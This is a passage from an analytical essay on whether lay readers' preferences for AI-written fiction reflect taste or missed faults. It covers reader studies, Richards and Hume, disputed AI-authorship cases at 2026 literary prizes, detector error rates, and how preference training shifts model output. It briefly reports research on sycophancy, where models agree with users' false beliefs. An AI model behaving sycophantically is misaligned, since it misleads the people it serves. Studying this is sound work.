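To apply this to real readers, Marco and colleagues used software to measure 17 features of every text. Some are simple, such as average sentence length, variety of vocabulary and the years of schooling a reader would need. Others estimate how positive a text is, how much its mood varies, how similar neighbouring sentences are in meaning, and how evenly the text covers its topics. The researchers then trained a separate model for each reader on pairs of texts that the reader had scored differently. The model learned to use the differences between the two texts' features to predict which one had the higher score.

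Finally, they sorted the readers into two clusters by how much each feature contributed to each reader's model. They didn't use information about who was an expert, but the clusters matched the split between expert and lay readers fairly closely.

| Texts | Readers | How often readers preferred AI | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 122 film synopses of about 80 words | 68 business students | 58% | Mostly "surface-focused" |
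| 1,056 stories from short prompts | 10 online workers | Human stories scored higher | Mostly "surface-focused" |
| 65 comic stories from one prompt | 10 creative writing students | 23% | Split |
| 180 synopses by Patricio Pron and GPT-4 | 6 critics | 13% | Mostly "holistic" |
| 48 stories, 12 of them from the *New Yorker* | 7 experts | 2% | Mostly "holistic" |

The models for "surface-focused" readers relied most on sentence structure, vocabulary and readability. Those for "holistic" readers relied more on range of topics, sentence rhythm, variety of rhetorical devices and emotional tone. The human stories that experts preferred were less cheerful than the AI ones and varied more in mood, which fits professional writers' complaints about unearned happy endings. But lay readers don't always favour AI. The online workers preferred human stories, probably because the AI stories they read came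 from models much weaker than GPT-3.5.

Marco and colleagues tested the models on pairs held out of the training data but published the scores only as a plot, without averages, so it is hard to say how well the models predict. They report that random forests, which combine many small decision trees, predicted better than logistic regression. Logistic regression on the differences between two texts amounts to the weighted sum above, put through the formula that reward models use. Real readers' choices therefore seem more complicated than a fixed set of weights, and the formula is best taken as an illustration.

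A more serious problem is that the lay readers and the experts judged different texts. A feature can help predict someone's choices only if it varies between the texts that person read. GPT-4's synopses averaged 0.78 for positive tone and Pron's averaged 0.05, so a critic who preferred Pron for his jokes would look like someone who cares about tone. The clusters may partly reflect what people read rather than what they value.

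The creative writing students offer a small check on this, because all the stories they read had the same subject, a fight between the hero of John Kennedy Toole's *A Confederacy of Dunces* and a pterodactyl. They split between the clusters, which might reflect real differences in taste among people with similar training. But each student read only 13 stories, fewer than the number of features, so the split could easily be noise.

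One of the features also looks miscalculated. Marco and colleagues define their vocabulary measure as a number of words divided by a number of stretches of text, which cannot be negative, yet they report averages of −646 for the human film synopses and −239 for the AI ones. They use that gap to argue that lay readers like a rich vocabulary, so that part of the lay profile is best ignored.

The 17 features also leave out much of what professional writers complain about, such as plot contradictions and unearned endings. Marco and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure narrative framing, references to other works or how engaging a story is.

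Even a much better version of this model couldn't rule out missed faults, because it estimates what people care about from what they choose. A lay reader might give theme a weight of 0.7 but notice only half of passage B's thematic development. For this reader, B is worth 0.12 + 0.28 = 0.40 and A is still worth 0.48. The reader chooses A, just as a reader who prefers easy prose would, and the fitted model would give theme too low a weight.

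### The reasons readers gave

Readers' explanations give some idea of what they noticed. In the experiment in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, which used imitations of 50 authors, both groups had to explain each choice and quote from the passages. Lay readers mostly praised passages for being clear, well organised and easy to follow. When a passage moved them, they tended to say so without saying what in the text had done it. Experts wrote longer explanations (126 words on average, compared with 79) and more often pointed to particular lines, the narrator's point of view or the structure of a sentence.

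Some of the published examples look like differences in taste, or at least in patience with difficult prose, because the lay reader noticed the same thing as the expert. In a pair of passages imitating Tony Tulathimutte, an expert liked the second for its odd, slangy voice, which suited a character who spends his life online. A lay reader also noticed the conversational voice, but had to reread the passage because of it and chose the plainer one. Another lay reader agreed that an abstract passage in the manner of Ben Lerner suited its subject, but preferred the alternative because its ideas were easier to follow.

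The reaction to an imitation of David Foster Wallace is less clear. A lay reader complained that the sentences were unbearably long and asked whether the author was trying to make the reader suffer. Wallace was famous for very long sentences, so this reader noticed the feature but apparently not the reason for it. Learning the reason might change their opinion of the imitation, but it wouldn't necessarily make the sentences more enjoyable.

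Missed faults are harder to find in these comments, because readers don't report faults they didn't notice. Two experts objected that one imitation of Annie Ernaux kept explaining the narrator's discomfort among richer people. Both preferred the version in which the narrator simply admits she didn't know what yogurt was. The researchers print no lay comments on this pair, so it is unclear whether lay readers overlooked the explanations, tolerated them or liked them.

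### Whether agreement shows that experts are right

Experts often gave the same reasons as one another, as in the two Ernaux comments. They also agreed about quality much more closely than lay readers did. One would expect this if experts were detecting something in the text that many lay readers missed.

This is also what we would expect if the writers had all learned the same rules. One of them said in an interview that students starting MFA programmes have all read the same books, and that the programmes push them to write in a specific, rather odd way. Another saw no difference between the sameness of AI prose and the sameness that American programmes encourage. The rules have also changed. According to the critic Mark McGurl, whom the researchers cite, "show, don't tell" was the slogan of the 1940s and 1950s, and "find your voice" later replaced it.

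Shared schooling doesn't make a judgement wrong, though. Radiologists agree about X-rays because they learned what to look for, and the tumours they find are real. The critics who compared Pron with GPT-4 in Spanish and English had different training from the MFA writers, and they also found AI fiction unoriginal. Their agreement makes it less likely that the verdict comes entirely from American workshops, although the critics and the MFA writers all belong to a literary profession with some common tastes.

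### Experts who doubted their own standards

Some experts became less sure of their verdicts. A few weeks after the judging, one researcher interviewed 21 of the 28 writers for about an hour each. Before the interview, each writer received a spreadsheet of 15 pairs of passages. In ten pairs, a judge had preferred an AI passage to the writer's own, and in the other five, the writer had preferred an AI passage to another person's.

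One writer admitted to "looking primarily for just readability" and worried that they had picked the easier passage over the more unusual one. Another said that first impressions dominate when people read short pieces without context, which favors polished prose. A third had felt confident imitating Roxane Gay, an author they admired, and now doubted their own command of language.

Some of this is weak evidence against the experts. Only the writers' beliefs about who wrote the passages had changed since the judging, and people rate the same words lower when they think an AI wrote them. The choice of pairs was also discouraging. The AI had won all 15, so even a writer who had nearly always preferred the human passage would have seen only the exceptions. Much of the distress was about failing to recognise AI prose, which is a different skill from judging its quality.

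The remarks about readability are harder to dismiss because they concern how the writers read the passages. They suggest that experts sometimes use the same criteria as lay readers, at least when the passages are short.

Several writers also responded by valuing the finished text less and the process, intention or human experience behind it more. A blind test can't capture that view, because readers don't know how a passage was produced. If many experts come to share it, their verdicts on unsigned passages will no longer measure everything they care about.

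### Richards's unsigned poems

Trained readers had already done badly in a much older experiment. In *Practical Criticism*, the critic I. A. Richards (1929) describes giving audiences at Cambridge and elsewhere printed poems without the poets' names. Most of his readers were undergraduates studying English. They received four poems at a time and had a week to write comments. About 60 per cent did so, and most of them went back to every poem at least four times.

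Some of their preferences look odd now. By Richards's rough count, 53 per cent of the comments on a sentimental poem by the army chaplain G. A. Studdert Kennedy were favourable, compared with 31 per cent for Gerard Manley Hopkins, 30 per cent for John Donne and 19 per cent for D. H. Lawrence. Richards warned against relying on these figures, because readers liked and disliked the poems for such different reasons. Davis quotes George Orwell's less cautious conclusion that many self-described lovers of poetry could no more tell a good poem from a bad one than a dog could do arithmetic.

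Orwell assumes that Donne's poem is better than the chaplain's, which someone who puts the difference down to taste would dispute. The result that disturbed Richards most doesn't depend on that assumption. A large proportion of his readers repeatedly failed to work out what the sentences in a poem meant. Donne's speaker, for example, asks the angels to wake the dead for the Last Judgement, then asks God to let them sleep a little longer so he has time to repent. A reader who misses this change of mind has misread the poem, whatever their taste. In further experiments, Richards asked people to paraphrase fairly simple figurative passages, and he reports that well under 30 per cent of a university audience could do so reliably.

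He thought that readers who fully understand a poem can nearly always tell how good it is. If so, most disagreements between lay and expert readers should disappear when both understand the text. The comments on the Lerner imitation are slight evidence against this, because that lay reader seems to have understood the abstract passage well enough and still preferred the other one.

Richards also listed ten causes of bad reading, two of which apply to this dispute. In what he called a stock response, a poem touches on a subject about which the reader has a ready-made feeling, and the reader enjoys that feeling, which owes little to the poem itself. This could explain why lay readers found some passages moving but couldn't say what had moved them. Experts are probably more prone to critical preconceptions, or fixed ideas about what good writing must do. Someone who has learned that writers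 should show and not tell may reject a sentence of explanation that the story needs.

Richards believed that even the most reputable scholars could make these mistakes. He also found that the same person could be baffled by one poem and perceptive about another, so an expert is not necessarily the stronger judge of a given text. Richards's book may exaggerate the confusion somewhat, because he chose which comments to print and left out many vague and non-committal ones.

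### Hume's qualified critic

The philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste*, tried to explain how some people could be better judges of art than others if beauty exists only in the mind. He thought a qualified critic needs good sense, an eye for fine distinctions, practice in judging the art in question, experience comparing many works, and freedom from prejudice. Where such critics agree, Hume takes their joint verdict as the standard.

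Hume illustrates fine perception with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste the wine in a barrel. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap.

Hume's essay suggests predictions about AI prose that researchers could test. He thought that florid, superficial beauty pleases at first but soon loses its appeal. If chatbot prose is like that, lay readers should enjoy it less when they reread a passage or read many more like it. He also thought that people admire crude work when they have nothing better to compare it with. That fits the early finding that online workers did a better job of judging a model's stories when they saw human stories alongside them.

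By these standards, the MFA writers are well qualified in practice and comparison but less so in freedom from prejudice, because they were judging their peers. Hume wanted critics to forget any friendship or rivalry with an author.

Hume did not think that every disagreement about a work means someone has missed something in it. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being mistaken at any age. Some readers are very sensitive to faults, and others forgive many of them for one fine passage. A lay reader who sees the clichés in a story and enjoys it anyway may be one of the forgiving readers.

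The comparison with the key is imperfect because anyone can see a key, whatever they thought of the wine. Hume's equivalent in criticism is the general rules of good writing, which come from what has pleased readers over time, so appealing to them can look circular. But he also explains how to use a rule on a critic who resists it. He would show the critic examples in which their own taste follows the rule, then show that the same rule applies to the disputed work. The critic must then admit, by their own standards, that they missed something.

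### A revision test

Researchers could turn Hume's procedure into an experiment by showing lay readers a supposed fault and seeing whether their verdict changes and stays changed. It might go like this:

1. A reader compares two unsigned passages, chooses one and marks anything in either that seems weak.
2. The experimenter points out a fault in the chosen passage, without saying who wrote the passage or who objects to it, and shows the reader other examples of the same fault.
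3. The reader says whether they agree that it is a fault, and chooses again.
4. A month later, the reader judges the same pair again, along with a new pair in which one passage has a fault of the same kind. Nobody reminds them of the earlier discussion.

The disagreement is about taste if the reader marked the fault at the start and chose the passage anyway, or missed the fault at first but still prefers the passage after seeing it. If the reader instead switches, holds to the new choice a month later and spots the same kind of fault without help, they had missed something that matters by their own standards.

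People also change their minds to please an experimenter, so some readers should hear an equally confident objection to a sentence that experts consider sound. Suppose 40 out of 100 readers switch after hearing about a real fault, and 15 out of 100 after hearing about an invented one. The real fault then accounts for only about 25 of the 40 changes. Experts should also be tested, by hearing the best case for the passages they rejected. If they switch as readily as lay readers do, their first verdicts should not be given special weight.

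The interviews with the MFA writers came fairly close to this, since the writers looked again at their earlier choices. But the researcher told them who had written the passages instead of showing them a fault, so that information alone could have caused any change in their judgments.

The revision test could show which kinds of fault make the expert verdict worth using as the final check, but it is no use for supervising a model because it relies on experts to identify the faults. Three examples suggest that the value of the expert verdict would vary a good deal with the kind of fault.

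A plot contradiction comes closest to the key in the barrel. If a character sits in a diner booth and later falls off a chair, the experimenter can put the two sentences side by side, and nearly everyone will agree that they conflict. Readers who missed the conflict were wrong about the story. They may still prefer it, as Hume thought readers enjoyed the Italian poet Ariosto despite his incoherent plots. A contradiction that ruins the ending, such as a murderer who was abroad on the night of the murder, should change many more verdicts. Experts are the stronger judges of contradictions, though a careful lay reader with enough time might do as well.

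Whether a phrase seems clichéd depends partly on what the reader has read before. "A silence you could cut with a knife" is vivid to someone who has never met it. The experimenter can supply the missing experience by showing the reader 20 other stories that use the phrase. Some readers will probably go off it, while others will say that they recognised it and didn't mind. Few are likely to change their verdict on a whole passage because of one worn phrase, so it would be more revealing to have them read ten stories by the same model and then judge the pair again. If their preference lasts through all ten, it is a real taste, but if it disappears by the fourth, it looks more like inexperience.

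Lay readers may miss a merit when a metaphor is difficult. In one of Richards's poems, by G. H. Luce, the speaker tells a cloud to puzzle the grazing cattle and "paint your pleasure on their flanks". The line seems like nonsense until one realises that the cloud's shadow is passing over the animals. Of the poem's readers, 37 per cent were favourable and 36 per cent unfavourable. Readers who reject the poem because it makes no sense to them, as many of Porter and Machery's participants did with human poems, haven't yet judged the metaphor. Once they understand it, they may like it, or they may find it fussy, in which case an expert would have no grounds for correcting them.

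But explanations can make empty lines look deep, so this version of the test also needs an eloquent explanation of a line that means nothing. Davis quotes a good candidate from one of GPT-3.5's imitations of Emily Dickinson, in which the speaker watches a bird and "felt the world amass". He finds the verb arbitrary there, though he notes that Dante Gabriel Rossetti used it intelligibly about clouds. If a clever explanation of that line convinced as many readers as the explanation of the cloud's shadow, that would be evidence that the explanations had persuaded readers rather than shown them something they had missed. Experts should hear both explanations too, since they have far more practice finding meaning in obscure lines.

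## Disputed cases at literary prizes and publishers

Prize judges read for quality and aren't asked to look for AI. In 2026 critics accused the winners of two short story prizes, Jamir Nazir and Simbarashe Kundizeza, of writing their stories with AI. Both men denied it, and both prizes cleared them after a review. The cases therefore don't show that expert judges mistook AI fiction for good human fiction. They are useful because they distinguish judging a story's quality from recognising whether an AI wrote it, two skills that people often confuse.

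### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

The Commonwealth Short Story Prize is for unpublished fiction by citizens of Commonwealth countries. According to the Commonwealth Foundation's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026), readers first assess the entries anonymously and draw up a longlist of 200. A chair and five judges then choose a shortlist of about 25 stories, five regional winners and one overall winner.

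The 2026 prize received 7,806 entries. The Caribbean winner, "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Nazir, is about a poor farmer who plans to murder his wife. In the Commonwealth Foundation's *Revisit the 2026 prize* (2026), the judge Sharma Taylor calls Nazir's language "precise yet richly evocative" and praises the story's restraint.

The literary magazine *Granta* published the regional winners online on 12 May. Six days later Nabeel Qureshi, a writer and researcher, posted on X that a story by ChatGPT had won the prize. In the New Statesman's *Art against the machine* (2026), Qureshi says he had read a great deal of AI prose and felt certain within a few sentences. He points to the pattern "not X, not Y, but Z", descriptions of things humming, and similes that stop making sense on a second look.

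Other people ran the story through the AI detector Pangram, which returned a score of 100 per cent. The score is the share of the story's segments that the software classified as AI text, not the probability that the author used AI. In Pangram's *AI is writing prize-winning fiction* (2026), Jenna Russell, a doctoral student and intern at the company, reports running every regional winner since 2012 through the detector. It flagged three of the five from 2026 and one from 2025. According to Scroll, it flagged none from before 2025.

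In *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*, the foundation's director-general, Razmi Farook (2026), replied on 19 May that the prize did not use AI checkers because giving them unpublished work raised problems of consent and ownership. Farook said that all the shortlisted writers had stated they used no AI, and that the prize had to rely on trust until a reliable test existed.

*Granta*'s publisher, Sigrid Rausing (2026), pointed out that the magazine had no say in choosing the winners. Her staff had shown the story to the chatbot Claude, which concluded that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". Claude also picked out a few passages with odd, specific details that models rarely produce without prompting. Rausing added that the AI's criticism might itself be biased. She did not say how often Claude is wrong about such stories, and its opinion is weak evidence without at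 least a rough error rate.

Nazir insisted that the work was his own. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) quotes a LinkedIn post in which he called detectors "completely unreliable" on highly polished human prose. He also told the *Observer* that chronic health conditions stop him typing for long, so he dictates his work and does little editing by keyboard. *Το διήγημα που κατηγορήθηκε ότι γράφτηκε από AI*, in the Greek magazine LiFO, describes a video released by the foundation in which he said that the story went through six or seven drafts. He said his phone showed only a few lines at a time, so he worked on each phrase separately before moving on. That habit could well produce a run of heavily polished sentences, one of the things that made readers suspicious.

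During a month-long review, the foundation interviewed all five regional winners about how they had worked and examined drafts, time-stamped documents and notes, again without using a detector. On 22 June, Farook (2026) announced in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* that the foundation was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories". *Granta* ended its partnership with the prize, citing its own editorial integrity. On 30 June, Nazir became the overall winner.

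### The argument about the story's quality

Some established Caribbean writers thought the story was bad, whoever had written it. Kevin Jared Hosein, who won the regional prize in 2015, told Global Voices that its metaphors and similes did nothing for the characters or the narrative and that its aphorisms were unearned. The Booker Prize winner Marlon James asked people to forget about AI for a moment and consider the line "The girl smiled like sunrise over a sink."

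The judges and the critics are both experts, and proof of who wrote the story would not settle their disagreement. The judges read anonymized entries, while the critics commented after the accusation had spread. Raj, Berg and Seamans found that people rate the same text lower when they believe AI was involved, so suspicion may account for some of the critics' harshness. The judges may have been too generous, since published comments on winning stories are meant to celebrate them.

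The text contained evidence both for and against AI authorship. A critic in the New Statesman's *Don't blame AI for bad writing* (2026) sets out the case against Nazir, including the constant humming and the strings of negations, but argues that many of the sentences are too baffling for a chatbot, because AI prose tends to be scrupulously grammatical.

### The Caine Prize

A similar dispute followed in the autumn at the Caine Prize for African Writing. Unlike in the earlier dispute, an outsider could seek evidence from the first publisher as well as the author, because the prize considers stories that have already appeared in print or online.

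On 6 October 2026 the Caine Prize named Kundizeza, who lives in Harare, as the winner of its £10,000 award. His story "The Blue Fighter" is about a family that falls on hard times after the father leaves his job to build fish tanks. Within a week the novelist Vauhini Vara reported in *The Atlantic* that Pangram had flagged almost all of it as AI-generated. The only exception was an excerpt from another author's poem, according to *Zimbabwe's Caine Prize Winner Rejects Claim He Used AI* (Mutsaka, 2026). Vara had also tested the earlier Caine-winning stories, and all of them tested as human-written.

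Kundizeza answered that he had written the story himself, without generative AI. In a statement that allAfrica's *It's My Work, I Stand By It* quotes at length, he traced the story to a residency in Ghana, where he read Vangile Gantsho's poem "my father's hands". The poem prompted him to write about his father, who had given up accounting, and about his family's hardships. He also rejected the idea that a change from his earlier style was suspicious, arguing that writers experiment and improve over the years.

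Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the prize's trustees, told Vara she wanted "proof that does not come from a machine", according to Literary Hub's *Is It or Isn’t It?* (2026). In MyJoyOnline's *Zimbabwean author denies using AI to write award-winning story*, she says she opposed using an AI detector as the final arbiter, and that *The Atlantic* should have investigated further before publishing.

The review took about a month. According to Fleming, in *African writing award probe finds ‘no evidence’ winning story was AI generated*, the prize interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and *The Shallow Tales Review*, which had first published the story. An independent digital forensics investigator analysed the metadata of Kundizeza's drafts. On 11 November the prize announced that it had found no evidence of generative AI and that the award stood. Associated Press' *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of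 AI writing allegations* (2026) reports that publishers who submit stories and all shortlisted writers will now have to make a declaration about AI.

Both prizes looked at how the story was written, information that readers and detectors don't have. Drafts that develop over months, along with an author who can explain the changes, are much better evidence than a verdict on the finished prose. This evidence still requires interpretation, because metadata records when a file changed, not where each sentence came from.

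### *Shy Girl*

In March 2026 Hachette cancelled the American edition of Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* and discontinued the British one after accusations that the book contained AI-written text. Ballard, who had first self-published the novel, told the *New York Times* that she had not used AI to write it, but that an acquaintance she had hired to edit that earlier version had used it.

On her account, someone other than the author could have put AI text in the book. Neither a reader of the finished pages nor a detector can tell who put it there. The withdrawal also shows little about Hachette's editors, who might have liked the plot and overlooked the prose, liked the prose, or relied on the book's existing audience.

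### How often detectors accuse human writers

According to the Indian Express' *Jamir Nazir’s AI-suspected story ‘The Serpent in the Grove’* (2026), Pangram says it wrongly flags about 1 in 10,000 human-written texts and gives the same rate for creative writing. At that rate, a prize that screened 7,806 human-written stories a year would wrongly flag about one. If the true rate for such stories were 1 in 100, it would wrongly flag about 78.

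If the foundation's review is right that none of the five Commonwealth winners used AI, Pangram wrongly flagged three of them, which would almost never happen at the company's stated false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000. That rate may not apply to this kind of fiction, because it is the company's own average and a panel with consistent tastes might pick several stories that share whatever feature triggers false positives.

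Pangram flagged none of the winning stories in the Commonwealth archive from 2012 to 2024, which would number 65 at five winners a year. This is evidence against the idea that Pangram generally mistakes literary prose from Africa or the Caribbean for AI text. But those stories have been online for years, so Pangram's developers may have trained it on some of them as examples of human writing, which would make it less likely to flag them than a new story.

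Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment is a cleaner test, because the researchers knew who had written each passage. Pangram flagged none of the 150 human passages as AI-written, though its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 2 per cent. The human writers also came from American creative writing programmes, so the result is little evidence of how Pangram handles Trinidadian or Zimbabwean English.

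Some older evidence supports the worry about bias. Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, calls detectors unreliable and biased against speakers of "non-standard" English, and links to Stanford research by Weixin Liang and colleagues (2023). They ran 91 English exam essays by non-native speakers through seven detectors, which wrongly flagged 61 per cent of them as AI-written on average. Those detectors are now out of date, and a short exam essay in simple English is very different from an ornate short story. The finding is a good reason to test current detectors on fiction from many regions, but it doesn't give their error rate.

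### Who comes under suspicion

A detector with the same error rate for everyone could still do unequal harm, because people choose whose work to check. If they test only the winners of African and Commonwealth prizes, all the false accusations will be against those writers. Radical Books Collective, an international group that runs book clubs and literary events, listed four Black authors caught up in AI or plagiarism scandals. The list included Kundizeza and Nazir, though Nazir describes himself as a Trinidadian of East Indian heritage. Wakatama told the BBC that she did not want Black writers' work to be the testing ground for software that was still "rough and ready".

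A list of known accusations can't show how large the imbalance is because it leaves out authors who were checked but not accused. Pangram also flagged a Maltese author. A fair comparison would require running the same detector on winners of many prizes, publishing every result, and confirming authorship independently.

Thélyson Orélien, a Canadian-Haitian author, left the competition for France's Prix Goncourt over allegations, which he denies, that he had used AI for his first novel. In November, a day after winning the prize, Philippe Jaenada admitted using AI. Brittle Paper's *Caine Prize Confirms Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza as 2026 Winner* (2026) links to a report on the questions of double standards that followed.

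Suspicion based on style falls more heavily on some human writers than on others. Global Voices quotes James O'Sullivan, who writes about the statistical analysis of literary style, as warning that public accusations will hurt writers whose prose resembles AI text. In the same article, the critic Lina Abushouk suggests why this could affect postcolonial fiction in particular. She argues that editors and prizes have rewarded a recognisable formula, full of atmosphere, landscape and endurance, and that language models have learned it from published books. A human writer who follows the formula would then sound like a chatbot because both learned it from the same prizewinning books.

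### Recognising AI text is a separate skill

Some people are extremely good at spotting AI text, and their skill seems to come from using chatbots. Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer tested this in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), before Russell's analysis of the prize archive. They asked annotators to decide whether a person or an AI had written each of 300 English non-fiction articles, and to explain their decisions. Half the articles were by people and half by AI models. Some of the AI articles had been paraphrased, or rewritten to seem human.

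Five of the annotators often used language models for writing, and their majority vote was wrong about only 1 of the 300 articles. Annotators who rarely used the models did about as well as guessing. The frequent users recognised words that chatbots favour and also noticed more general qualities, such as formality and a lack of originality.

This agrees with Sears and Weisberg's finding that experience with AI tools helped lay readers identify AI stories, but self-reported expertise in fiction did not. It also makes it less surprising that the MFA writers sometimes failed to recognise AI prose, since their training may not have covered GPT-4o's habits.

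The skills of judging fiction and recognizing AI text overlap a little. An editor who objects to stock phrases because they don't work in the story will notice some of the same sentences as a heavy user of ChatGPT who has seen those phrases before. But phrases that chatbots overuse might appear several times in a good human story and be absent from a bad AI one.

The result for articles also may not carry over to prize fiction, because novelists have more reason than journalists to use figurative language, such as a grove that hums. The 0.3 per cent error rate comes from a vote of five people, so it doesn't apply to a single reader posting on social media. The experiment also used only 150 human articles, too few to distinguish a false-accusation rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100, and that difference would matter a great deal to the entrants of a large competition.

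Qureshi had the sort of experience that made the five annotators accurate. If the foundation's conclusion is right, that experience led him to a confident false alarm. Thousands of people read prominent stories online, and mainly the few who become suspicious post about it, so even generally reliable readers will make some public mistakes.

### What the prizes cannot measure

Scoring the judges or their critics would require knowing who wrote the stories. The reviews are the best evidence available for the two prizewinners, and they support their writers. Neither review examined the thousands of losing entries. Perhaps the Commonwealth readers rejected hundreds of AI stories for being dull, without wondering who wrote them. That success of literary judgement would not have become public.

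To compare judges' ability to assess stories with their ability to detect AI authorship, a prize could plant some AI stories among its entries, provided the judges agreed in advance. The judges would rank all the entries as usual, and only then guess which were by AI. The organisers would remove the planted stories before making any awards. A judge might rank the AI stories near the bottom without identifying any of them, or identify all of them after ranking several highly. Comparing the rankings with the guesses would show how closely the two abilities are related, which arguments over a winner's authorship cannot do.

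For a sandwiching experiment, only the ranking matters. Everyone involved already knows that a model wrote the work, so the expert at the end doesn't have to detect AI.

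## What models learn when lay preference is the training signal

Reader studies measure how much lay readers and experts disagree about finished passages. A developer who trains a model on lay readers' choices pushes it towards whatever those readers prefer. If lay readers are only careless, their errors make training less efficient, but the model still moves in roughly the right direction. If they share a preference that experts don't, training can move the model away from what experts value, and hiring more lay readers makes that worse.

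### Noise and bias

Suppose experts would give a story 5 out of 10. Lay readers add a point on average because they enjoy its tidy ending. Mood, haste and personal quirks also make their individual scores vary by about two points either side of 6. The average of 100 readers will almost certainly be between 5.6 and 6.4, because averaging cancels most of the individual variation but doesn't remove the extra point for the ending.

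Averaging ratings removes the noise, or variation between readers, because their errors point in different directions, but it doesn't remove a bias they share. Bias here means a shared departure from the expert verdict, whether or not the experts are right. If lay readers as a group put more weight on readability than experts do, the average of their ratings does too. Marco and colleagues object to treating all disagreement about literature as noise around one true score.

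A bias does harm when it favours some drafts over others, such as those with tidy endings. Reward models use only the differences between scores, so a bias that added one point to every story would not affect them.

### Choosing the best of 16 drafts

The following example uses invented numbers to show how much this can matter. A model writes 16 drafts of a story, lay readers score them, and the developer keeps the draft with the highest average score. This method, called best-of-N sampling, does not change the model's weights, but it favours high-scoring text just as preference training does, and its effect is easier to calculate.

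In this hypothetical example, lay scores averaged over an unlimited number of readers, which removes all noise, have a correlation of −0.3 with expert quality, so drafts that lay readers like tend to be slightly worse by expert standards. A single rater has a reliability of 0.1, meaning that only a tenth of the variation in that person's scores reflects the shared lay opinion. That reliability is low but not far-fetched, since Fleiss' kappa among the lay readers in Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon's experiment was between about 0.08 and 0.26.

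The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of $k$ raters when one rater has reliability $r$:

$$r_k = \frac{k r}{1 + (k-1) r}$$

With 19 raters, the number who judged most pairs in that experiment, the reliability is 1.9 divided by 2.8, or 0.68. Noise multiplies the correlation with expert quality by the square root of the reliability. The correlation is therefore −0.3 × √0.1, or about −0.09, for one rater and −0.3 × √0.68, or about −0.25, for 19 raters.

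If scores follow a bell curve, the highest of 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying this by the correlation gives the expected expert quality of the chosen draft, compared with a draft picked at random:

| Lay raters | Reliability of their average | Correlation with expert quality | Expert quality of the chosen draft (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | −0.09 | −0.17 |
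| 19 | 0.68 | −0.25 | −0.44 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | −0.30 | −0.53 |

A draft 0.44 standard deviations below average is better than only about a third of the drafts, so the developer would have done better to pick one at random. Using one rater does less harm than using 19 because a single rater's choice is closer to random.

If the correlation is +0.3 instead, every sign in the last column reverses. The chosen draft is 0.17 standard deviations above average with one rater and 0.44 above with 19, so extra raters are worth paying for. A developer therefore needs to know the sign of the correlation before deciding how many lay readers to hire.

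The reader studies don't establish whether lay and expert preferences are positively or negatively correlated. Lay readers and experts disagreed about whether prompted AI passages were better than human ones, which suggests a negative correlation. But both groups liked GPT-4o's passages more after it was fine-tuned on an author's books, which suggests a positive one. Neither comparison was between drafts by the same model. Some such drafts may contradict themselves or stop making sense, and both groups would presumably reject those.

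### Why the top-scoring drafts matter most

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result. Their subject is sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with a user's false beliefs, but the theorem applies to any trait $g$ that can be measured in an answer. Choosing the best of $N$ changes the average amount of the trait by

$$N \,\text{Cov}\left(g,\, U^{N-1}\right)$$

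where Cov is the covariance and $U$ is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than this one. In the example above, the formula reduces to the correlation times 1.77.

With 16 drafts, $U$ is raised to the fifteenth power. A draft at the 95th percentile of lay scores gets a weight of about 0.46, while one at the 50th gets 0.00003, so the result depends almost entirely on the highest-scoring drafts. A developer who checked only the overall correlation between lay and expert scores could miss disagreement about these drafts, since the two groups could agree fairly well overall because both reject the incoherent ones.

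Shapira and colleagues derive a similar result for preference training. The change in how often a yes-or-no trait appears is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of answers that have the trait before training. If nearly all of a model's stories explain their own moral, raters have few alternatives to reward, and even excellent raters will change little at first. The raters' preference has the largest effect when half of the stories explain their moral.

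In their experiments, reward models often scored sycophantic answers higher, and this changed behaviour in every set-up tested. Their remedy is to subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward. A similar penalty could be applied to needless exposition, but somebody would have to recognise it first, and lay supervisors may lack that skill.

### Originality after preference training

Some of the earliest evidence from trained models comes from the Creativity Index, a measure of originality that Lu, Sclar and colleagues introduced in *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2024). It estimates how much of a text someone could assemble from phrases already on the web, using a reference collection of 900 million web documents.

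The Creativity Index measures what percentage of a text's words fall outside any run of words also found on the web, and adds up the percentages for a range of minimum run lengths. For example, the first six words of "For the first time in years, Agnes whistled" might appear together on the web, while no run of five or more words that includes "Agnes" does. With a five-word minimum, only "Agnes" and "whistled" would count as new, so the sentence would be 25 per cent unique. With a seven-word minimum, the whole sentence would be unique.

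Lu and colleagues compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that had also been through preference training. The index was 30.1 per cent lower in the preference-trained versions when only exact matches counted, but only 8.9 per cent lower when close paraphrases counted too. They suspect that the models had settled on wording that people like, which would explain why the fall was mostly in surface phrasing.

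The comparison behind the 30 per cent figure doesn't isolate the effect of preference training, though the figure is widely cited as that effect. Models such as Llama 2 Chat learned from example answers before any rater compared their outputs, and those examples may have caused part of the fall. The models are also several generations old.

A lower Creativity Index doesn't necessarily mean worse writing, since a phrase can be new because it makes no sense. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) tested the index against expert preferences. Novelty as judged by a language model helped predict which text experts would choose, but adding the index did not improve the prediction. The paper also suggests that crowd and expert preferences may differ because crowd raters don't always notice expressions that make no sense in context.

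### Typicality bias

A model can also lose variety and write much the same story each time. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute part of this to typicality bias, a tendency to prefer familiar text. Psychologists have long found that people like what they have seen before and judge statements that are easy to process to be better and truer. Porter and Machery gave a similar explanation for why lay readers like AI poems.

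In simplified notation, Zhang and colleagues' formula for the score $s$ that raters give to an answer is

$$s = q + \alpha \log b + \text{noise}$$

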